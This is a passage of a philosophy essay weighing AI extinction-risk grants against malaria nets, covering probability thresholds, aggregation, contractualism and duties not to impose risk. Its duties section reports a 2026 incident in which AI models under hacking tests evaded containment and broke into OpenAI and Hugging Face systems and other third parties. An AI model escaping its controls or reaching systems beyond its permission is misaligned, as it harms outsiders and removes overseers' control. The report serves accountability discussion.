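Someone who ignores unlikely states asks how likely a particular gift is to change what happens. That can be very improbable even if a catastrophe is not, just as a single vote almost never decides an election that is certain to have a winner. People who worry about AI often reply that a catastrophe isn't improbable. A 2018 paper that Kosonen cites gives a median expert estimate of 5%, and Greaves and MacAskill's very conservative figure for a catastrophe this century is 0.1%. Both exceed any threshold in use, so the danger is far more probable than the mugger's magic, but neither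 is the probability that a particular gift would prevent a catastrophe.

Proposed thresholds vary widely. Kosonen reports that the French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, because a 56-year-old man had that chance of dying within a day and reasonable people ignore it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought worried nobody. Safety regulators often treat a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million to an exposed person as negligible.

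The philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold is far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He worked it out from the St Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. Monton would pay $50 to play, which amounts to ignoring the chance of 50 tails in a row. He thinks each person may set their own threshold, within reason. Kosonen finds that acceptable for personal choices but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is better for the world.

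The table applies these thresholds to the chance of making the difference between extinction and survival, at the AI grant's rate. The hypothetical career is 40 years of work that does as much good as donating $250,000 a year.

| What the donor assesses | Chance of preventing extinction | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | 1 in a million | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
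| A $5,000 donation | 1 in 2 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| A career worth $10 million | 1 in a million | Ignored | Ignored | Just counts | Counts |
| The $100 million AI grant | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A field that spends $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The same dollar can therefore be worthless or enormously valuable, depending on what else the donor gives with it. The researcher in the second row would fall below the one-in-a-million threshold if they retired a year early. Under Condorcet's threshold, and assuming 100 trillion future people, a $70 million grant saves 700 million expected lives, while a $69 million grant counts as saving none. Davis and Wildeford call this a kind of attenuated fanaticism, because an option just above the threshold can still dominate everything else.

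Published estimates of one person's effect are lower than the example rate. Using Greaves and MacAskill's figures, Kosonen estimates that giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of what the example rate implies. The same gift would lower the risk by 1 in 50 trillion if spent on pandemic prevention. For asteroid detection, the figure is 1 in 33,000 trillion, below even Monton's threshold. She adds that people who work directly on the problem, or who have very large sums to give, may have a chance too big to ignore.

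### Seatbelts and other ordinary precautions

Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that an American has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a car accident over a decade. That is roughly 1 in 4 million on any given day, so someone who applied the one-in-a-million threshold to each day separately would never wear a seatbelt.

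The obvious fix is to assess seatbelt use over a lifetime, which easily passes the thresholds. The same approach helps small donors much less. A person who gives $5,000 to AI safety every year for 40 years has a 1-in-50-million chance of preventing extinction, which still fails every threshold in the table except Monton's. Voting is a closer comparison to these donations, since one person rarely decides an election even over a lifetime of voting.

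Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply to chances of one in a million or more, though he accepts that far smaller chances, such as 1 in 10⁶⁰, may need different treatment. He notes that the chance of a planet-killing asteroid strike is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and that most of us are glad somebody is watching for them. But that is the probability of the strike, and each contribution to asteroid detection has a far smaller probability of changing the outcome.

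### Reasons to ignore small chances

Monton's main argument is that people live only once. Suppose you can choose between $990 for certain and a gamble that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 million and otherwise loses $10. The gamble is worth a cent more on average. Anyone who could repeat it millions of times should take it, but someone with a single try will almost certainly lose $10.

Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, replies that the fate of the world depends on a huge number of decisions by different people, so if enough people take gambles that are very unlikely to succeed, some will eventually succeed. Kosonen notes that this holds only if the gambles are sufficiently independent. AI safety grants all bear on the same event, so Wilkinson's reply supports them less than it supports a thousand unrelated medical research projects.

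Nicholas Smith thinks people may ignore tiny chances but don't have to, and he compares decisions to carpentry. A builder who needs a board 10.5 cm wide can accept one that is 2 mm off, because every practical activity has some tolerance for error. But the builder knows the hardware will still fit, and Smith needs a similar reason to think that ignoring a small chance of saving everyone does no damage.

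Hayley Clatterbuck tries to justify a threshold for ignoring very small probabilities in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*. She separates known chances, such as the odds on a fair roulette wheel, from guesses that reflect our ignorance about how the world works. Evidence has a limited resolution, just as a ruler marked in centimetres can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide. If our evidence can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from none, we may treat it as none. This gives a reason for having a threshold and a rough idea of where to put it, though the threshold changes as the evidence improves.

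Clatterbuck's argument probably applies to the AI grant, since nobody can measure whether $100 million cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 or by nothing. But it doesn't explain why the donor should treat the cut as zero. If the cut could be anything from zero to 2 in 100,000, the midpoint fits the evidence just as well. Clatterbuck accepts that rounding down looks reckless when an error in one direction would be much worse than an error in the other, as when a cheap missile might stop an asteroid. She finds it more acceptable when an action has small chances of both benefit and harm, and nobody can compare them. So her defence of rounding down is strongest for AI projects that could easily backfire, such as some attempts to influence policy.

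### What a threshold costs

In Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, you are on your deathbed and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you die that night.

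Anyone who wants to avoid this must either refuse at least one swap that offers vastly more life for a tiny extra risk, or deny that if one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

With a threshold, you eventually refuse a swap, but the outcome still isn't sensible. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, you would accept 9,205 swaps and then stop, holding a ticket with a 99.99% chance of being worthless.

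Beckstead and Thomas also show that what you should do can depend on galaxies you will never reach. Suppose some people may exist in a distant galaxy, with a probability just below your threshold. An act here with a minute chance of creating the same number of people could push the total probability of that many people existing above the threshold, so that it counts in full. You might then prefer this act to one that is far more likely to create far more people. Wilkinson uses similar cases to defend fanaticism, but fanaticism has difficulties too. Kosonen cites a proof by Jeffrey Russell that nobody can consistently ignore distant galaxies in every such choice and also always prefer options that offer better odds of good results.

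Like the donor who squares probabilities, a person who ignores probabilities below a threshold can accept a series of swaps that guarantees a loss. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that one kind of sure loss seriously undermines this view. It arises because adding the same uncertainty to two options can reverse a person's preference between them.

Suppose a donor with Buffon's threshold has a ticket with a 1-in-5,000 chance of saving 100 million people, which is worth 20,000 expected lives. The donor prefers the ticket to saving 10,000 people for certain. Now suppose either option will work only if two coins both land heads. The ticket's overall chance falls to 1 in 20,000, so the donor ignores it and pays a small fee to switch to the other option. If both coins then land heads, the ticket's chance is back to 1 in 5,000, and the donor pays again to switch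 back. However the coins land, the donor would have done better to keep the ticket.

Monton and Smith advise people to judge similar choices made over time as a group, which prevents some losses of this sort. Kosonen says this approach doesn't work here.

### Judging a whole group's efforts

The most damaging counterexample to thresholds involves many people. In Richard Chappell's version, an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth, and a billion people can each fire a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If everyone fires, the chance of success is about 63%. But if they all ignore chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody will pay to fire a missile and everyone will die.

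Kosonen thinks people who ignore probabilities below a threshold must accept that humanity should let the asteroid hit if they judge each person's efforts separately. They can avoid this only by considering what the whole group could achieve, but then AI safety counts too. Greaves and MacAskill expect $1 billion of AI safety spending to cut risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which in her view is too much for the group to ignore. Kosonen concludes that thresholds give no reason to reject longtermism either way.

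Her argument is a convincing reply to anyone who dismisses AI safety because a single donation is too small to matter. But it gives no reason to pay the mugger, because he either has magical powers or doesn't, and a billion people paying him would make success no more likely. Donations to AI safety do together raise the chance of success, at least until the best projects run out.

It is again hard to decide who belongs to the group. Kosonen considers including everyone who shares a goal, or everyone whose decisions resemble yours closely enough that your choice is evidence of theirs. If the group is too small, its members can still jointly let a disaster happen. If it includes everyone who ever faces a small chance of doing good, people may hardly ever be able to ignore such chances. The group's total spending matters too. If AI safety spending is only as effective as the pessimistic version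 of the AI grant, the whole field needs to spend $10 billion to reach Buffon's threshold.

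## Whether small risks to many can outweigh grave harm to a few

A donor who counts even the smallest chances must still decide whether small chances spread over many people add up. The AI grant cuts each living person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and nobody gains more than that. The case for the grant therefore depends on aggregation, which means adding up benefits or harms across people, so that many small ones can outweigh a few large ones.

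The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example against unlimited aggregation. A technician is getting painful electric shocks from broadcasting equipment, and we can free him only by interrupting the World Cup final for ten minutes. Many people think we should free him, no matter how many millions are watching. There are three main positions on such cases:

- **Full aggregation:** add everything up. Enough annoyed viewers would justify leaving the technician where he is.
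- **Non-aggregation:** help whoever has the most at stake, whatever the numbers. One person with two broken legs then comes before a million people with one broken leg each.
- **Partial aggregation:** add up only those harms that are serious enough compared with the gravest one. Many lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

### Comparing claims one person at a time

Scanlon's example supports contractualism, the view that an act is right if we can justify it to each affected person individually. People may object only on their own behalf, and they can't pool their objections. The technician can object to severe pain, while each viewer can object to losing ten minutes at most. Numbers can still matter when the stakes are equal. Scanlon thinks we should save two people from death rather than one, because otherwise the second person could complain that we acted as if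 they weren't there.

When harm is uncertain, contractualists must decide whether a person's claim depends on the risk they face beforehand (ex ante) or the harm they end up suffering (ex post). The philosopher Emma Curran gives an example in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A million people face a fatal disease, and exactly one will die. A pill would protect everyone but make them all nauseous, and each person would sensibly prefer a one-in-a-million risk of death to the nausea. Ex ante, everyone has a reason to refuse the pill. Ex post, withholding it leaves one person with a complaint of death, which is far graver than any one of the million complaints of nausea.

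### The example grants, claim by claim

Suppose the net grant covers 40 million people and prevents 20,000 deaths, so each person's risk of dying falls by 1 in 2,000. Ex ante, each person's claim to the net grant is 50 times stronger than anyone's claim to the AI grant.

A large enough policy reverses the ranking. If it cut everyone's risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, each person's claim would be 20 times stronger than a claim to a net. At the AI grant's rate, this would cost $100 billion. Spending $5 billion at the same rate would cut the risk by 1 in 2,000, making the two claims equal.

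The reversal doesn't happen on the ex post view. Without the nets, about 20,000 people will die, and each has a complaint of nearly certain death. Extinction kills everyone or nobody, and Curran's method discounts each person's complaint by the chance that our act makes no difference. Without the AI grant, there are then 8.2 billion complaints, each worth 1 in 100,000 of a death.

| Option | People covered | Strongest claim, ex ante | Strongest claim, ex post |
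|---|---|---|---|
| Treating one patient who will otherwise die | 1 | Nearly certain death | Nearly certain death |
| Policy that cuts extinction risk by 1 percentage point | 8.2 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Malaria nets | 40 million | 1 in 2,000 | Nearly certain death |
| AI safety grant | 8.2 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI safety grant, pessimistic | 8.2 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

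The hen grant is not in the table because standard contractualists think only people have claims of this kind. Someone who accepts partial aggregation for other reasons could count the hens, but would first have to decide whether a hen's year in a cage is serious enough to weigh against a child's death.

### Curran's case against longtermism

In a 2022 working paper, Curran compares treating ten patients, which almost certainly saves their lives, with funding AI safety research in a country of 100 million people. Each citizen has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of being killed by AI, and the research halves it. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. Curran argues that opponents of full aggregation should nevertheless treat the patients, whichever way they combine their views:

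- **Ex ante, without aggregation:** each patient faces nearly certain death, and each citizen stands to gain only a 1-in-2-million cut in risk.
- **Ex ante, with partial aggregation:** the citizens' claims are too weak to add up. Her test is whether someone may let another person suffer the larger harm in order to avoid the smaller one. Nobody may let ten people die to avoid a 1-in-2-million risk.
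- **Ex post, without aggregation:** either AI kills all 100 million people or it kills none of them, so there is no group of 50 whom the research can expect to save. Each citizen has a complaint of death, discounted by 99.99995%.
- **Ex post, with partial aggregation:** such heavily discounted complaints don't count against nearly certain deaths, and the research will almost certainly save nobody.

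If the citizens' risks were independent of one another, the research would probably save about 50 of them, and someone who accepts partial aggregation ex post should fund it. So the ex post objection applies to dangers that affect everyone at once, such as extinction.

Curran's chapter extends the argument to future people. She assumes they have the same kind of complaints as people alive now and that our choices don't change how many there will be, so her argument doesn't depend on a person-affecting view. A longer future adds claims without making any of them stronger. Counting 100 trillion future people therefore puts the AI grant 50,000 times ahead of nets only if their claims can be added together.

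She also looks for long-term projects that a contractualist could support. Leaving money in trust or speeding up progress might help future people fairly reliably. But if progress came five years sooner, each person would probably be only slightly better off, so each person's claim would still be weak.

### The volcano objection

The same reasoning seems to rule out ordinary disaster prevention. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can either remove the danger or pay for treatment that will save one man, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but Donald's claim is far stronger than any resident's. Curran admits that this is hard for contractualists to accept, and she offers two possible solutions, both ex post.

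One answer is to judge whole programmes. A single project may never save anyone, but a government that prepares for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions almost certainly will. She objects that, unless we allow some aggregation, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives would still lose to a rescue that is certain to succeed, and that a useless project could qualify by joining a good programme.

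Her other answer depends on why the odds are low. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings work, and the only doubt is when an earthquake will come. The longer the buildings stand, the more likely they are to save someone. Our chance of preventing a catastrophe in the far future, by contrast, is low because we can't control the far future, and waiting longer doesn't raise it.

The danger from AI this century doesn't fit either answer well. It may be a single event, so a programme can't rely on preventing some disasters out of many. If the risk is 10%, even a policy that removed all of it would have a 90% chance of saving nobody. A strict contractualist would have to leave that risk in place to save Donald, which is even harder to accept than leaving the volcano alone.

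### Heikkinen on duties and high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill claim that doing what is best for the far future has the best results and is often a duty. They argue that the stakes are high enough to override the moral limits that normally stop people from pursuing the best outcome, much as saving ten people from a murderer would override the rule against lying.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, replies to the 2019 version of their paper that it matters how the stakes are divided among people. In the murderer case, each person who would die has far more to lose than the person who hears the lie. But suppose letting one person die would prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe. Even if the total harm from broken nails is enormous, people who reject full aggregation will say we must save the person.

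Heikkinen gives two examples of how longtermists rely on adding up benefits in this way. Lisa can spend $1 million to save one life, or to set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for at least a million people over hundreds of years. Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would make a real difference to about a thousand extremely poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a tiny chance of greatly helping a vast number of future people. Trying to prevent extinction resembles the second option in both examples. It is unlikely to succeed, and even if coming into existence is a benefit, it is plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty.

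Greaves and MacAskill argued that small benefits must count, because people can have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war even though they barely help any particular person. Heikkinen replies that under partial aggregation small benefits count unless they compete with something much graver, so people should vote unless doing so means leaving someone to die.

Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against these views rather than try to accommodate them, because few real projects offer large and reliable benefits to people in the far future.

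### Does contractualism really favour nets?

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, makes the ex ante case for nets. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes them. In one example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Fischer thinks Amy's claim probably wins, although helping the others saves four times as many lives in expectation. The example grants have almost the same proportions. A claim to a net is 50 times stronger than a claim to the AI grant, and the AI grant saves about four times as many lives.

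People who accept partial aggregation could disagree about both cases. If a child saved by a net lives another 60 years, a claim 50 times weaker than the child's is like a claim against losing 14 months of life. Whether that loss is serious enough to count against a death is a matter of judgment. If it is, the claims to the AI grant add up and the grant ranks above the nets.

Fischer and his co-author concede that AI safety beats malaria nets if the danger to people alive now is high enough and the money reduces it enough, but they doubt that most people hold such views about the risk. They also accept that a tiny risk of an extreme harm can give someone a strong claim to help. For example, cutting one person's chance of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% might matter more than cutting another's chance of death from 20% to 10%. But they think AI-caused torture may be very improbable,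 and that nobody could justify ignoring a child with malaria to make such torture slightly less likely.

Readers of the post objected that the argument doesn't support funding bed nets. Sleeping under a net cuts a person's risk of death by only 1 in 2,000, so a patient who will certainly die without a $100 million treatment has a claim 2,000 times stronger. The donor would have to save that patient and let 20,000 other people die, only because nobody can name them in advance.

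Fischer called this problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He suggested that people have weaker claims to very large sums, and that a donor can use contractualism to choose among options they already take seriously. He thinks every moral theory has terrible implications in some cases, so he prefers to look for actions that several theories support.

The philosopher Johann Frick's solution is to treat individual claims as only part of morality, so that the total effect on people's wellbeing can sometimes override them. Heikkinen adopts this view and therefore has to stipulate, contrary to what longtermists believe, that Sarah's AI donation isn't overwhelmingly better in expectation.

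### Francis's revision

The ex post view avoids the bias towards people we can name, but Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that it fails by its own standards. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and anyone holding the winning ticket dies. You can stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. On the ex post view, the 99% chance that someone will die makes the broken fingers irrelevant.

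Now suppose Bill is the only person with a ticket. His risk is 1 in 100 million, and it is clearly fine to prevent the broken fingers instead. We already accept risks like this when we drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, because the trip slightly endangers pedestrians. Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries, so if the broken fingers count in one but not the other, the difference must come from combining Bill's claim with other people's, which opponents of full aggregation object to.

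Francis keeps ex ante claims but argues that a claim can be strong in one way and weak in another. On this view, a 1-in-10,000 risk of death should count for only a ten-thousandth of a death when we add up claims. It should still count when it competes with a certain death, because the person at risk could die, but it should not be strong enough to make a broken finger irrelevant.

In Francis's main example, you can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers all die. The New Yorkers' claims count, and together they amount to 800 expected deaths, so you should protect New York. By the same rule, the nets take priority over the $100 million treatment for one patient. The AI grant and the nets then rank as they do when we simply count expected lives among people alive today.

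Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless you let everyone in Texas have a migraine. On Francis's revised view, you should prevent the migraines if there are enough of them, because no individual Californian is in much danger. Joe Horton, who defends full aggregation, thinks it would be bizarre to combine this with the claim that no number of migraines can outweigh the death of a person we can name. Francis answers that most of us already treat the cases differently. On a rough estimate, making in-flight entertainment systems may cause 100 to 330 deaths a year through air pollution, but it is far from obvious that we should stop making them. If the same factories killed a few identifiable people each year, the case for closing them would seem much stronger.

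### Future people's claims

Marina Moreno defends a stricter view in *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (*Intergenerational Justice Review*, 2022). She follows the philosopher John Taurek, who asked for whom it is worse if five people die rather than one. None of the five suffers more than their own death. If a medicine could save either five people or one, Moreno would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

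The size of the future still matters on a non-aggregative view on which we should help the person with the strongest claim. The strength of a claim depends on how much the person stands to gain and how badly off they are. Most people who will ever live will probably live in the future, so the person with the most to gain and the person with the worst life are probably among them. But this reasoning holds only before we consider the chance of helping them, and Moreno concludes that non-aggregation probably doesn't support longtermism.

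Moreno also explains why people who reject aggregation might still agree on a policy of saving the greater number. If nobody yet knows which group they will be in, the policy improves everyone's chances of being saved. People alive today can't reach that agreement with future generations, because they already know they would be in the smaller group.

It isn't clear that people who may never live have claims at all. Rethink Priorities assumes for the sake of argument that they do, but points out that the claims would be weak. They are weakened further by the tiny chance that any particular person will be conceived. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even with the parents fixed, the chance that they will conceive a given child is about 1 in 700 quadrillion.

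One reader thought this argument had unacceptable implications. Suppose a camper leaves broken glass in the woods and a child cuts their foot on it 20 years later. No particular child was ever likely to be the victim, yet the camper should have buried the glass. Fischer replied that leaving it was callous, whether or not any child had a claim. He accepted that if burying the glass meant neglecting someone's urgent needs now, the future child couldn't reasonably object.

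A contractualist could instead give the claim to whoever turns out to be alive, so that the odds of being conceived no longer matter. But even if existence were worth as much to future people as survival is to us, each future person's claim to the AI grant would only be as strong as that of someone alive today, and so far weaker than a claim to a net. Whether future people have claims matters much more if small claims can add up, because there may be 100 trillion future people.

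## Duties not to impose risk, duties to rescue, and claims of justice

Contractualists compare the example grants without considering who put people in danger, but on many other duty-based views this matters a great deal. On these views, a driver with faulty brakes must repair them before she sets off, even if spending the money on malaria nets would save more lives, because she would be the one endangering pedestrians.

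### When exposing people to risk wrongs them

*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) draws on the ethics of risk. It starts from the view that each person has a claim not to have others put them at risk, though good enough reasons can override it. Those reasons have to be stronger if the possible harm is severe, if the person hasn't agreed, if somebody else stands to gain, or if the person who gains is also the one who decides. It also matters whether there was a safer way to get the same benefit. An old hermit who swims alone, knowing he might drown, wrongs nobody, but someone who risks a stranger's life to make a fortune does wrong even if the stranger comes to no harm.

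Nobody can ask 8.2 billion people for permission to impose a risk, and if each of them had a veto, driving and flying would be wrong. One common answer is that such risks are acceptable because nearly everyone both imposes them and gains from them. This fits advanced AI poorly, because an AI company's managers make the decisions and its owners and customers gain the most, while a farmer who has never used its products bears the same risk of extinction. He would also have something to gain if Bostrom (2026) is right that superintelligence could greatly lengthen people's lives, and if the medicine reached him. But he would still have had no say, and slower development might have brought him the same medicine at a lower risk.

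Developers can't claim they were unaware of the danger, since heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Suppose a company believes that releasing a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk is then 100 times the 1-in-a-million level that safety regulators often treat as negligible. A release with a 1-in-a-million chance would meet that standard, but the expected death toll would still be 8,200. A hundred such releases would bring the total risk to about 1 in 10,000.

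In July 2026, AI systems harmed outsiders on a much smaller scale. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced, when the models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to other third parties' systems.

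The outsiders had no say in the tests, and OpenAI could have prevented the harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and failed to act on them. That makes the breach look more like negligence than bad luck. The known harm was to computer systems, so it provides little evidence about how likely extinction is, but it shows that outsiders can be harmed when a company's containment fails.

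A company that harms outsiders also owes them an account of what happened. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. It later reported that it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check the effects on third parties. It also said it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, on an independent assessment of how the models behaved.

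### Developers, governments and donors

Suppose a developer's spending on making its own systems safer is as cost-effective as the pessimistic AI grant. Counting only people alive today, $100 million of this spending would save 8,200 lives in expectation, while the same amount spent on nets would save 20,000. Judged by expected value, the developer should buy nets. On a duty-based view, it must pay for the safety work or stop building the systems, for the same reason that the driver must repair her brakes.

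Governments don't usually create the risk, but they can stop companies from imposing it, and protecting people from one another is one of their basic tasks. A company can't get consent from each person it puts at risk, and a legislature's approval can be an imperfect substitute. The legislature's voters are only some of the people at risk, so governments have reason to make agreements with one another.

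An outside donor didn't build the AI systems and can't forbid them, so she has the same sort of reason to reduce their risk as she has to prevent malaria. Her choice therefore depends on how much good each grant does. If the pessimistic figures are right, she should choose bed nets. If she pays for safety work that a company would otherwise have paid for itself, she mostly saves the company money. She might do better to fund groups that press governments to enforce the companies' duties.

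Some donors are closer to the developer's position. A donor who made her fortune from AI shares has profited from the risk, so by reducing it she is partly putting right what she helped to cause. Similarly, the hen grant has a stronger claim on people who eat eggs from caged hens, though their first duty is presumably to stop buying those eggs.

### Risking extreme suffering for other people's benefit

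Knutsson thinks a risk of great harm is especially hard to justify when the aim is a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. If an injured person needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain, we may drive them to hospital a little less carefully than usual, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but we may not drive like that to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

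He then applies the principle to the far future. A happy civilisation spread across many planets would be a pure benefit to the people in it. Trying to bring it about also creates a chance of extreme suffering, probably for different people from those who would have been happy. None of the victims could have agreed to that risk. Knutsson concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should generally keep to measures that also lower the risk of vast suffering, or at least don't raise it. His examples include preventing wars between great powers and helping victims of aggression defend themselves.

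On this view, the billion future lives that the AI grant adds no longer count as a reason to impose risks on anyone. The 82,000 expected lives saved among people alive today still count, because preventing a death reduces something bad. Knutsson would treat extinction through involuntary deaths much like any other mass death. Ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and the end of the species adds no separate moral concern.

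Critics can reply that preventing extinction doesn't impose anything on future people, just as a lifeguard who saves a child isn't responsible for whatever the child's grandchildren later suffer. Knutsson leaves open whether some failures to act count as imposing a risk, but he thinks saving a life makes the suffering of that person's descendants possible. If so, this counts against nets as well as AI safety. The hen grant ranks highest, since he favours measures that make lives less bad without changing how many there are, and he mentions protecting animals who would exist anyway.

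Rules against causing harm have a wider problem, which MacAskill and Mogensen call the paralysis argument (outlined in Southan 2022, *Paper summary*). Even a drive to the shops changes who is born, so over the centuries it leads to murders that would not otherwise have happened, along with many acts of kindness. If the harms we cause count for more morally than equal benefits, then the drive and nearly everything else we do are wrong.

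One solution is to count a harm only if we have some reason to think our act makes it more likely. We could then ignore the chance that driving to the shops leads to a distant murder, because the drive is as likely to prevent one as to cause one. We would still have to count the risk of releasing an AI system that might kill everyone.

### Distance, certainty and numbers

The best-known argument for a duty to rescue strangers is Peter Singer's. He argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it, just as we ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Chugg, in *What we don't owe the future*, recalls Singer's claim that distance is irrelevant, so a child with malaria 20,000 kilometres away deserves our help as much as one next door.

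But the pond differs from the example grants in more than distance. Someone at the pond can see which child needs help and can almost certainly save them. A donor who buys nets can be confident of saving about 20,000 people but will never know which of the 40 million people covered would otherwise have died. The AI grant protects everyone, though it will almost certainly not end up saving anyone's life.

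If we owe rescue only to people we can identify, neither grant fulfils the duty, and the donor must again save one named patient instead of thousands of others. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen finds it plausible to give identified people some priority, but extremely implausible to give them absolute priority.

In expectation, the AI grant saves 4.1 times as many people alive today as the nets do. A donor who thinks a near-certain rescue counts for more than 4.1 times as much as a long shot with the same expected benefit should choose the nets. With the pessimistic figures, the nets are the better choice even if the donor gives certainty no extra weight.

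Counting 100 trillion future people would raise the required weight to 50,000, which is hard to defend. But a duty of rescue may not cover them, because people who never exist are never in danger.

### What the rich may owe the poor

Thomas Pogge has argued that the rich are less like the bystander in Singer's drowning-child example than like the person who pushed the child in. Rich countries do most to shape the rules of world trade, patents and lending. Those rules let a dictator sell his country's oil and borrow in its name, and leave its people with the debt. Others point to colonial conquest, or to carbon emissions that do the most damage in countries that emitted little. On these accounts, money for the global poor is compensation, and withholding it wrongs them even if the money would do more good elsewhere, just as someone who owes a neighbour $1,000 can't settle the debt by giving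 the money to an excellent charity.

Critics doubt that global economic rules are to blame for poverty. Mogensen notes that the share of people living in extreme poverty almost halved between 1990 and 2010 under much the same rules. Pogge's supporters answer that we should compare the present with what fairer rules would have achieved, and that people who do less harm each year still owe compensation for the harm they have done.

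If the debt is real, it takes priority over the example grants, at least for whoever owes it, which may be governments and companies more than a private donor. Nets also may not be the right form of payment, because people who are owed money can usually decide how to spend it.

The claims of the poor also apply directly to AI, since people in poor countries face the same risk of extinction as Californians and have even less influence over the companies building it. But *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a blog essay critical of MacAskill's longtermism, accepts that we may have duties to future generations and warns that talk of them can be an excuse to delay justice for the mostly poor communities already harmed by extraction and pollution.

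### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics make a similar complaint about AI. Systems in use today can reproduce bias, spread misinformation and put people out of work, and the critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from the victims. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes this view, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An opinion piece in The Wire suggests that the people who build and profit from AI are leading the warnings partly because it is far easier for them to point to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they already cause.

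Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain in 2024. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

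The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* (first) | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* (first) | +0.12 |
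| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction without consistently making them less worried about anything else. The only decrease was in the expected impact of immediate harms, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the third, larger study. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

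This is good evidence against one version of the objection, that frightening headlines make the public care less about present harms. But the experiments measured only people's opinions after they had read five headlines. The critics also worry about what legislators work on, what newspapers print over several years and what foundations fund.

Messages about extinction may be too weak to crowd out much attention to present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these messages have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, people who want governments to act on extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. The Hugging Face breach is relevant to both debates because it harmed companies and happened through a loss of control over AI systems.

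### Whether high stakes override these duties

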